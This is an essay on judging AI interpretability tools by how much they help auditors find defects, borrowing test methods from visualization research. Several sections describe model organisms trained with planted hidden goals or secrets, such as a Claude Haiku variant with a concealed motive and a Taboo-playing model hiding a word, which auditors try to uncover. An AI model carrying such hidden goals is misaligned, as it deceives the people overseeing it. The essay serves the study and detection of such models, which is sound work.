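# Scoring AI interpretability tools by task performance, with methods from visualization research

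## What interpretability tools show and how they are usually judged

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model turns its input into its output. Researchers need it because nobody writes a modern model's rules by hand. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model predicts text well. When the model runs, it cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Anyone with a copy of the model can print these numbers, but people can't tell what they mean just by reading them.

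An interpretability tool turns a model's inputs, activations or weights into something a person can read. One of the main uses of these tools is auditing. An auditor, who may be a person, a team or an AI agent, searches a model for defects such as a hidden goal or a habit of relying on the wrong evidence, ideally before the model's public release. Many auditing tools now exist, but it is hard to tell which ones work. Researchers who design charts had a similar problem and learned to give people tasks and measure whether a chart helped. How far their approach applies to AI depends partly on what the tools produce.

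### Four kinds of output

A saliency map is a heat-map laid over the model's input. Suppose a model examines a chest X-ray and puts the probability of pneumonia at 91%. The map might show the X-ray in grey with a red patch over the lower left lung, where red marks the pixels that supposedly contributed most to the 91%. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, work through a similar case, in which a physician has an X-ray, a model's risk score and an explanation such as a saliency map, and must decide whether to order a biopsy. Saliency maps for text colour words instead of pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat every heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more to the model, and such a claim can be false.

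A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to split each activation into many features, few of them active at once, and to rebuild the activation from those few. A person or another AI model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a feature in one of them that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek and Russian, and also on a photograph of the bridge. The auditor receives a list of such labels. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a sparse autoencoder. The agent could pick tokens in a transcript and get the fifteen most active features at each one, with a short description of each. These descriptions can mislead, because they may fit a feature's strong activations but not its weaker ones. *Comments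 on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time that the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

The logit lens shows guesses at the next word. In its last step a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix, W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the activation h at some middle layer, and prints the token with the highest score:

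top guess = argmax softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of the activation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the lens to the open model Llama-3.1-70B while it wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake. The result is a grid with one row per layer and one column per token. In the column for "eau", the word "water" appeared in an earlier layer than "eau" did. The same happened with the English equivalents of "lac" and "soleil", but not with small grammatical words such as "du". Readouts from early layers are harder to interpret, and on some models the method fails more generally. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it yields no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, two older open models.

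The newest tools give their output in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model given extra training to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on a model that plays the party game Taboo, giving hints towards the word "tree" without ever using it. The researchers ran the model on a prompt, copied its activations into placeholder positions in the oracle's own prompt, and asked about the secret word, which the oracle named correctly. The oracle's training had covered questions about models' standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and guessing the words before or after a passage, but had never included activations from a model with an implanted secret. The training method is still changing, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems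 with the tasks on standing instructions and on guessing words.

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. In the paper's introductory example, Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break, before it has written any of the second line, already mentions an ending on "rabbit". Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), shows that the same description also contains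 invented details, such as a quoted phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the text.

### Trust, plausibility and faithfulness

The obvious way to judge an explanation, whether it is a red patch or a fluent sentence, is to ask people what they think of it. A trust rating is a user's own report of how much they trust a model or an explanation, and researchers usually collect it with a questionnaire. The one in *Features of Explainability* (2022) has eight items, including "I am confident in the app. I feel that it works well" and, scored in reverse, "I am wary of the app". A related questionnaire in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) asks users to rate on a five-point scale whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough.

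A plausibility rating is a person's or model's judgement of how convincing an explanation looks. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often assess plausibility by asking people directly, or by measuring how closely the words a tool highlights match those people highlighted in the same text.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful at all. Suppose the pneumonia model has learned a shortcut. Most of the sick patients in its training data came from one hospital, whose X-ray machine stamps a letter in the corner of each film, and the model relies on the stamp. A company builds a saliency tool for this model and, wanting maps that doctors will like, trains the tool on outlines that radiologists drew around diseased lung tissue. Twenty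 radiologists try the tool and give it an average trust rating of 4.6 out of 5, and the red patch is where they would have drawn it on nine films in ten. An engineer then blanks out the red patch and runs the model again, and the probability of pneumonia goes from 91% to 90%. When she restores the patch and blanks out the stamp instead, the probability falls to 12%.

An auditor would be better off without this map, because it draws attention away from the corner where the defect is. The case is invented, but this kind of failure is realistic. Jacovi and Goldberg note that training systems to imitate human explanations favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They also think that people's opinions should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need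 the explanation.

The engineer used erasure, which is one alternative to asking for opinions. It involves removing the parts of the input that supposedly matter and checking whether the output changes. A weakness is that it treats each part's contribution as independent. If two parts of an image are each enough for the diagnosis, blanking out either one changes nothing, even though the model uses both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar for tools that write sentences. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the couplet, converted the original and edited text back into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. This is decent evidence that "rabbit" in the description corresponded to something the model was using, but it doesn't test the description's other claims. Jacovi and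 Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any summary loses information, so they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) examines 18,254 papers on explainable AI from a large database. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user interview" in the title or abstract, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had actually tested their explanations on people. The true share is probably much higher, because a paper can include a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. The questions used in the 128 studies are more worrying than the small number of studies. In many, researchers asked participants only whether they found the method explainable,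 yes or no, or which of two explanations was better when one had obvious flaws such as grammatical errors.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard classification of the alternatives, which sorts evaluations by how close they come to actual use.

At the most realistic level of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, real users do their real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or students get hints from a homework program and then take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim credit researchers in visualization and human-computer interaction with a strong tradition of this kind of testing. They also want to measure how much an explanation helps compared with one written by a human expert, which is a demanding standard. The drawback is that good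 experiments take a lot of experts' time, which is expensive.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation judges an explanation without human participants, using a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with humans have shown that the property is a good proxy.

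The scheme ranks evaluations by realism and doesn't separate those that measure opinion from those that measure performance. Its human-grounded level includes both choosing the better of two explanations, which is a plausibility rating with two options, and predicting the model's output, which has a right answer. The scheme also predates AI agents that can carry out an audit. An agent looking for a hidden goal in a language model does something close to the real task without a human, and none of the three levels quite covers that.

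Unvalidated proxies can be badly misleading. One such proxy is the score used to train natural-language autoencoders, which measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which the describing network was first trained on deliberately false descriptions. By the end of training, the autoencoder captured 68% of the variation in activations, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. Only under 8% of the normally trained version's claims were true. The autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower reconstruction score, 61%, yet 64% of its claims about a text's general theme are true. The comparison is loose because the models and their training differ, but ranking the three by reconstruction score would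 put the most truthful one last.

### Scoring a tool by the defects it helps to find

The proposal under examination is to judge a tool by results. Give it to some auditors and withhold it from others, keep everything else equal, and see which group finds more of the defects. The difference is the tool's uplift:

uplift = performance with the tool − performance without it

A utility test scores a tool by how much it improves performance on a stated task with a known answer. Guo and colleagues express the same idea in terms of decision theory, where an explanation's value is how much it improves someone's decisions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, favor this approach because questionnaires, in their view, reveal users' opinions but little about whether an explanation works. They suggest, for example, training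 several game-playing agents on different goals, showing people an agent with an explanation, and having them pick its goal from a list.

Their suggestion works because the experimenters chose the goals, so they know the answer. When auditors look for natural defects, which arise unintentionally in ordinary training, there may be no known answer to check their findings against. An auditor who reports that a model is clean may be right or may have missed something. Researchers therefore use planted defects, which are faults or hidden behaviours that they deliberately put into a model. A model trained to carry one is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. The Taboo player with its secret word is an example.

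In one such test, Anthropic used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single planted motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor had to identify the motive. With a natural-language autoencoder, and without access to the data that had implanted the motive, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

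The size of an uplift depends on what access the auditors without the tool have. Comparing against auditors with no access to the model at all would overstate the value of every tool. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any chatbot user can. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's activations or weights. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and both kinds of sentence-writing tool are white-box. These tools need the cooperation of whoever holds the model, and they take expertise or computing power to run, so it matters whether they find anything that an auditor could not have found by talking to the model.

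Jacovi and Goldberg object to reading too much into such scores. They imagine a heat-map over text that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. Their performance improves even though the map has no connection with how the model reached its answer. The objection has less force in auditing, where the goal is to find a fact about the model itself and a tool with no information about the model would not help. But it still applies, because an auditor can get from a description full of invented details to the correct hidden motive if the general theme is right. A high uplift is therefore a good reason to give auditors the tool, but only weak evidence that any particular sentence it produces is true.

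## What trust and plausibility ratings fail to measure

The radiologists in the invented pneumonia case gave high ratings to a map that hid the defect. Researchers have found similar but usually smaller gaps between ratings and usefulness in real experiments. Gaps also appear when language models give the ratings.

### More trust, fewer caught mistakes

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people do better with the explanations they trust more. Participants judged from 24 photographs of plates of food whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each plate and was wrong on a quarter of them. It explained its answers either by showing four photographs of plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

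The analysis covers 102 people recruited online. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, half of them with similar plates and half with ingredient lists. The 65 gave these results:

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
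| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 68% found that version more helpful, but they caught fewer of its mistakes. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

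The trust ratings were a good guide here to whether to show explanations at all. People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they also answered more accurately (74% against 68%). But the ratings were a bad guide to what kind of explanation to show, which is the decision people face when choosing between two interpretability tools.

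In another experiment, 183 people did a common substitute for the real task, in which they saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. This time they trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates (3.55 against 3.40), and 62% said they would prefer that version for judging fat content. People who had judged fat content themselves preferred the other version. Accuracy at predicting the AI was 64% with both, so the substitute task also did not show that one kind of explanation was better for catching mistakes. This casts some doubt on the middle level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, where predicting a model's output is a standard task.

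Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a plate of food they can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the prediction task found ingredient lists more demanding, so people doing the real task may have skipped the lists more often. In a small study that fits this account, eleven people did the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them think harder, and eight preferred the similar plates.

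### Explanations across many experiments

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "370 studies" as evidence that explanations do little for decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes, not 370 studies, from 106 experiments in 74 papers. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in units of standard deviation. People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference to either figure.

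This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, which could easily hide an effect. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (g = 0.30), although this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the papers had varied feedback experimentally, so the link may not be causal. If it is, auditing is a hard setting for explanations, because an auditor looking for natural defects rarely finds out afterwards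 whether a conclusion was right.

Newer evidence is more favorable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People's performance improved more over working alone when the AI they worked with gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The analysis is exploratory, and human-AI combinations still performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

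### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how far saliency maps depend on the model. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and compared the saliency map at each step with the original. This soon destroys what the classifier had learned, so a map that could help someone debug it ought to change.

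Some maps did. The simplest kind is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the list of pixel values and S is the network's score for a class. It measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and it was sensitive to the random weights. Guided backpropagation computes almost the same thing but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients, a third method, gave a mixed result. On a photograph of a small bird, the outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, even though the map no longer agreed with the original about which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it.

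In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a network could only memorise them. The trained network gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. When applied to this network, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without access to any network. Its output closely resembled the maps from the methods that had failed.

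*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. When it uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on other images. Visual judgement is still unreliable, though, because a person looking at a guided backpropagation map of the original images couldn't tell whether the network was trained or random.

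### Why a good rating needs no contact with the model

The reason is easy to see if we write a person's rating as

r = g(e, b)

where e is the explanation and b is what the person already believes. The model can affect r only by affecting e. If a tool produces nearly the same e for a trained network and a random one, even the most careful rater will give both nearly the same score. And when e does depend on the model, the rater still has only b to check it against.

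Ratings therefore rise with anything that makes an explanation easier to accept, such as fluent wording. In some of the studies that Suh and colleagues examined, participants could reject an ungrammatical explanation without thinking about the model. Familiar signs of competence also raise ratings. Two of Buçinca's participants inferred reliability from the form of the explanation. One trusted the similar plates because they showed that the AI "had data backing it up", and the other reasoned that an AI able to recognise steak would know about its fat content.

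Of the influences on these ratings, agreement with prior belief causes the most trouble for auditing. Auditors usually don't expect a model's defects, so a truthful explanation of a defective model should look wrong to them. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. Uninformative explanations can also raise performance scores. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, even randomly highlighted words helped people spot fake hotel reviews.

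### Automatic scores for feature labels

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to rate, so researchers have one language model write the labels and another, the scorer, test them. The scorer reads a label and predicts where the feature will be active in new passages. There are three common versions of the test:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity.
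- In detection, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlights fit the label.

Asking a scorer to predict a feature's activity from its label is better than asking how convincing it finds the label, because the predictions can be wrong. But they are checked only against the feature's own activity. A high score therefore means that the label describes when the feature is active, but doesn't show whether the feature reflects anything the model learned.

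Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that fed the network new random noise for each occurrence of a word.

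A likely explanation is that a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time. An autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "dog", and the scorer can use the correct label "the word dog" to predict the feature's activity well, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. Label scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. So trained networks do contain more than random ones, but the average label score mostly doesn't reflect the difference.

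In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and did about as well at editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). The comparison is a little unfair because the version that did best on labels could still move its feature directions some way from their starting points, so it had real room to learn. A test on artificial data avoids this problem because the researchers knew the true features. Three of four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of them while reproducing 71% of the variation in the data.

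Researchers can design scores that pass such checks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses images in which people have marked the concepts, and one of its scores falls to near zero for an untrained autoencoder. But people have to annotate the concepts first, and an auditor may be looking for one that nobody thought of.

An accuracy score also means little without the score of a rule that ignores the label being tested. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, stored on the public site Neuronpedia. The site had cropped most of the passages so that the feature's peak fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted, without reading the label, reached 97.9% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative items. The language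 models that read the labels reached 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the highlights from the site's code, and the scorers don't seem to have used the shortcut, although only 16 items per scorer could have revealed it. The labels did carry information. On passages cropped at random, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activity when it read the right labels and at 0.01 when it read shuffled ones.

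Scores for single features can be very unstable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), five almost identical labels for one feature, all about algebraic equations, got simulation scores from −0.18 to 0.73 depending on which passages the researchers drew. Averages over many features are steadier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran a standard benchmark with different random seeds and found that the average label score varied by only about 0.5%. But the average score couldn't reliably distinguish four variants of the same autoencoder design, which is the kind of comparison developers use it for.

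Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether label scores predict usefulness. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models and compared their label scores with how well their features worked for steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the autoencoder with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, the correlation dropped to about zero. These results make label scores a poor substitute for measuring uplift in an audit. They don't settle how well the scores would predict that uplift, because steering is a different task from auditing and a language model judged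 how well the steering worked.

### What ratings are good for

A rating questionnaire takes minutes, whereas a utility test for an auditing tool needs models with planted defects and many hours of auditors' time. Buçinca and colleagues accept that insisting on realistic tasks could slow the field down, and they want ratings to complement performance measures. Ratings are a sensible way to find out whether a display is confusing before paying for a full test.

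Ratings may also predict adoption. People will probably stop using a tool they distrust or find tiring, and then it can't help them find defects, however well it performed in the laboratory.

Misplaced trust is worth measuring for its own sake, but that requires comparing people's reliance with the tool's correctness. A simple measure is

reliance gap = P(user agrees | AI is right) − P(user agrees | AI is wrong)

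Someone who accepts everything scores 0, and someone who accepts only correct advice scores 1. The food experiment allows a rough calculation because each question had two possible answers, so participants who answered wrongly after a wrong recommendation had agreed with it. With similar plates, participants agreed with 78% of the AI's correct recommendations and 37% of its wrong ones, a gap of 41 percentage points. With ingredient lists, they agreed with 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. Ingredient lists received the higher trust rating but left participants less able to tell good advice from bad.

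Researchers could do the same with auditors by asking them how confident they are in each finding about a model with a planted defect. If a tool raises auditors' confidence in true and false findings equally, it would score better on a trust questionnaire, even though the auditors would be no better at knowing which findings to act on.

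## How visualization researchers test displays with set tasks

Visualization researchers usually test a display in a laboratory experiment. They choose a question that the data can answer, such as which of two regions sold more, and have people answer it using different displays of the same data. They compare the displays by how many answers are right and how long each one takes. In some experiments, each person uses one display. In others, everyone uses all of them, which keeps a few unusually good readers from skewing the comparison, but people may improve with practice.

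Both accuracy and time matter, because a display can do well on one and badly on the other. *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (Munzner, 2009) describes an experiment that compared an animation with two still displays for showing trends. People worked faster with either still display than with the animation, and they were also more accurate with one of the still displays, a grid of small charts.

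### Bar charts against pie charts

The classic experiments are in *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984). Cleveland and McGill, two statisticians at Bell Laboratories, split the reading of a chart into ten basic judgements and ranked them by how accurately they expected people to make them:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along identical scales that don't line up
3. length, direction and angle
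4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

They then tested part of the ranking. In the first experiment, 55 people looked at 50 bar charts, some with bars side by side and others with segments stacked into bars. Dots marked two bars or segments on each chart, and people estimated at a glance what percentage the smaller was of the larger. People can compare bars that start from the same baseline by the position of their tops, but they have to compare segments higher up a stack by length. Every arrangement showed the same ten pairs of values, so any difference in accuracy came from how the values were drawn.

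In the second experiment, 54 people judged ten sets of five numbers, each drawn once as a bar chart and once as a pie chart. They estimated each of the smaller values as a percentage of the largest. Cleveland and McGill dropped a few people who hadn't followed the instructions, which left 51 in each experiment, and scored each answer as

error = log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

On this scale, one extra point means an error about twice as large. The 1/8 keeps the score finite when someone gets the answer exactly right.

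The average score was 2.01 for pie charts and 0.97 lower for bar charts, so errors were 1.96 times as large with pie charts. Converted back, these scores correspond to typical errors of about 4 percentage points with pie charts and 2 with bar charts. Pie charts did better in only 3 of the 40 comparisons. In the first experiment, errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for length as for position, depending on the arrangement. *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (Heer and Bostock, 2010) later replicated this work with people recruited online.

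The results are clear but narrow. The experiments compared position only with length and angle, and the two statisticians based the rest of their ranking on older psychological research and their own reasoning. They also assumed that people see patterns, the main purpose of most charts, more easily in charts they read more accurately. They gave persuasive examples, such as five numbers that are hard to put in order as pie slices but easier as dots on a scale, but their experiments didn't measure how easily people saw patterns. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments, people's preferences changed with the task, which shows why this kind of assumption needs testing.

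Cleveland and McGill found no difference in accuracy between people with technical jobs and people without technical training, presumably because everyone has practice at judging lengths. Davis, Pu and colleagues argue, however, that a ranking for the average person can hide differences between individuals. Audits probably depend on the user far more than chart reading does, because few people know what to look for in a model.

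### Hiding a plot in invented data

Cleveland and McGill could compute the right answer to every question. Someone searching a large collection of records for signs of a crime has no answer key, and researchers who build displays for such work can seldom get the real records or find analysts who can describe their problems. According to *The VAST Challenge*, a history of the Visual Analytics Science and Technology (VAST) Challenge, the organisers created the contest to fill this gap. Every year since 2006, they have published realistic but invented data with known events embedded in it.

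*Evaluating Visual Analytics at the 2007 VAST Symposium Contest* describes a contest in which participants searched a mixed collection of data for evidence of illegal and possibly terrorist activity. The organisers had written the scenario, so they could check what each team found. The SEMVAST Project archives such data sets, most with solutions, so that other researchers can score their own tools. The contest organisers still write the scenarios, and the VAST Challenge (2024) used entirely synthetic data.

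Contests lack the controls of an experiment, since teams bring their own tools and a winning team may simply have better analysts. Scores from a hidden plot can also be very noisy. A report quoted by He, Suh and colleagues describes students who worked with VAST data and found either most of the answer or none of it, because anyone who stumbled on the key clue could easily work out the rest. When results are all or nothing, small experiments can easily miss a real improvement. If a tool raised the success rate from 40% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 100 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Audits of models with a single hidden motive have the same problem.

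Tests with a planted answer also don't count people's false findings unless researchers record them separately. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which over 60% of students' findings from a data display were false.

### Picking the real plot out of a lineup

In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed a method for checking whether a pattern that someone sees in a plot is really there. It works like a police lineup. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) illustrate it in *Graphical Inference for Infovis* with maps of cancer deaths in Texas. Suppose the real map seems to show clusters. The researcher generates 19 null maps, in which the deaths follow no spatial pattern, places the real map among them at random, and asks someone who has never seen it to pick the map that looks different.

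If the real map is no different from the others, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. This is the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With K independent viewers, of whom k pick the real plot, the p-value is the probability that at least k would do so by luck:

p = P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(K, 1/20)

In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 viewers picked the real plot from a lineup, compared with the three or four expected from guessing. If the viewers' choices were independent, the p-value would be about 0.001, but the published value is 0.0171. The values probably differ because an accidental oddity in one plot can attract several viewers who see the same lineup, so their choices aren't fully independent.

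Failing to pick out the real plot doesn't prove that it contains no pattern. Wickham and colleagues also suggest showing people only null plots and asking what they see, to teach them how much structure appears by chance. Their example is a set of nine histograms of pure noise, where it is easy to find peaks and invent explanations for them.

*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) uses lineups in the way closest to auditing, because the researchers planted faults in simple statistical models. They fitted straight lines to simulated data, but in some cases the true relationship was curved, and in others the amount of noise varied across the data. They then plotted the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted line, and hid each plot among 19 from correctly specified models. 443 people made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups, including 36 with no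 real plot, which the researchers used to calibrate the p-values.

The study compared the viewers with numerical tests, each designed to detect one kind of fault. In the main analysis, the numerical test flagged 69% of the curved cases and the viewers flagged 32%. For uneven noise, the test flagged 76% and the viewers 56%. Li and colleagues count this in the viewers' favor, because many of the faults that only the numerical tests flagged were too slight to matter. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behavior in a model might well prefer the more sensitive test. The viewers' real advantage was that nobody had to tell them what kind of fault to look for, whereas the test for curves lost much of its power on the most complicated curve because its recommended setting suits simpler ones.

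Lineups can also compare displays. In *Graphical Tests for Power Comparison of Competing Designs*, Hofmann, Follett and colleagues (2012) propose drawing the same data in different designs and seeing which design helps more people find the real plot. This is in effect a utility test that controls for guessing. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) applies the method to plots that show whether data follow a bell curve.

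### Where a study can go wrong

A display can win such a test and still be useless in practice. Munzner's nested model explains how, by dividing the design of a display into four levels and naming what can go wrong at each:

- **Wrong problem:** the intended users don't have the problem that the display is meant to solve.
- **Wrong task or data:** the problem is real, but the display shows something that doesn't help with it. Early web researchers drew maps of the links between pages to help people who felt lost, although nobody needs such a map to find a page.
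- **Wrong encoding:** the display shows the right thing in a form that people can't read well.
- **Bad algorithm:** the software is too slow, or it draws something other than what the designer specified.

A mistake at one level carries down to every level below it, so a readable display of the wrong thing still fails. Mistakes lower down can also mislead researchers about the levels above. If people do badly with a display, the designer may have chosen the wrong data or drawn the right data badly. A laboratory study mostly tests the encoding. It can't reveal that the display addresses the wrong problem, because the researchers set the task. To check for this, Munzner recommends observing and interviewing the intended users.

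In *The Challenge of Information Visualization Evaluation* (2004), Plaisant complains that the tasks are too simple. Citing a survey of about fifty user studies, she writes that participants usually have to locate or identify something and rarely have to compare, rank, cluster or correlate. This is because a laboratory task has to be short and have a definite answer, while a biologist may study one data set for months and end up answering a question she didn't have at the start. Some researchers have responded by dropping set tasks and counting the insights people report. Plaisant also objects to adding scores across tasks, because different tools did best on different tasks in her own experiments, so the mix of tasks can determine which tool gets the highest total. Pandey, Syeda and Borkin add that when researchers choose tasks ad hoc, they can pick the wrong ones or leave out important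 ones.

Harder tasks have problems too. Plaisant helped organise a 2003 contest with three pairs of tree-shaped data sets, about 40 general tasks, and open-ended tasks for each subject area. After five months there were eight entries, which the judges found very hard to compare. No team used the smallest pair, evolutionary trees with about 60 nodes, probably because its realistic tasks required working with biologists.

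### What carries over to models

The parts of these experiments correspond closely to the parts of an audit:

| Testing a display | Testing an interpretability tool |
|---|---|
| Data set | Model |
| Display | Tool's output |
| Analyst | Auditor |
| Plot hidden in synthetic data | Planted defect |
| Null plots | Tool's output on models without the defect |
| Errors and time | Defects missed, false reports, and hours or computing power spent |

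Munzner's first three levels apply fairly easily to interpretability tools. At the first level, researchers might plant defects of a kind that nobody needs to find. At the second, a tool might list features that respond to single words when the defect is a motive running through whole conversations. At the third, a tool might present the right information as thousands of vague labels, too many for any auditor to read.

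The comparison between charts and interpretability tools fails at the fourth level. A chart is a known function of its data. In a bar chart, each bar's height is proportional to its value, so anyone who doubts a bar can measure it. Munzner spends little time on whether the software draws the chart correctly, since readers can usually see this from the picture. An interpretability tool's output is not guaranteed to depict anything in the model, and an auditor can't find out whether it does by looking at it more carefully.

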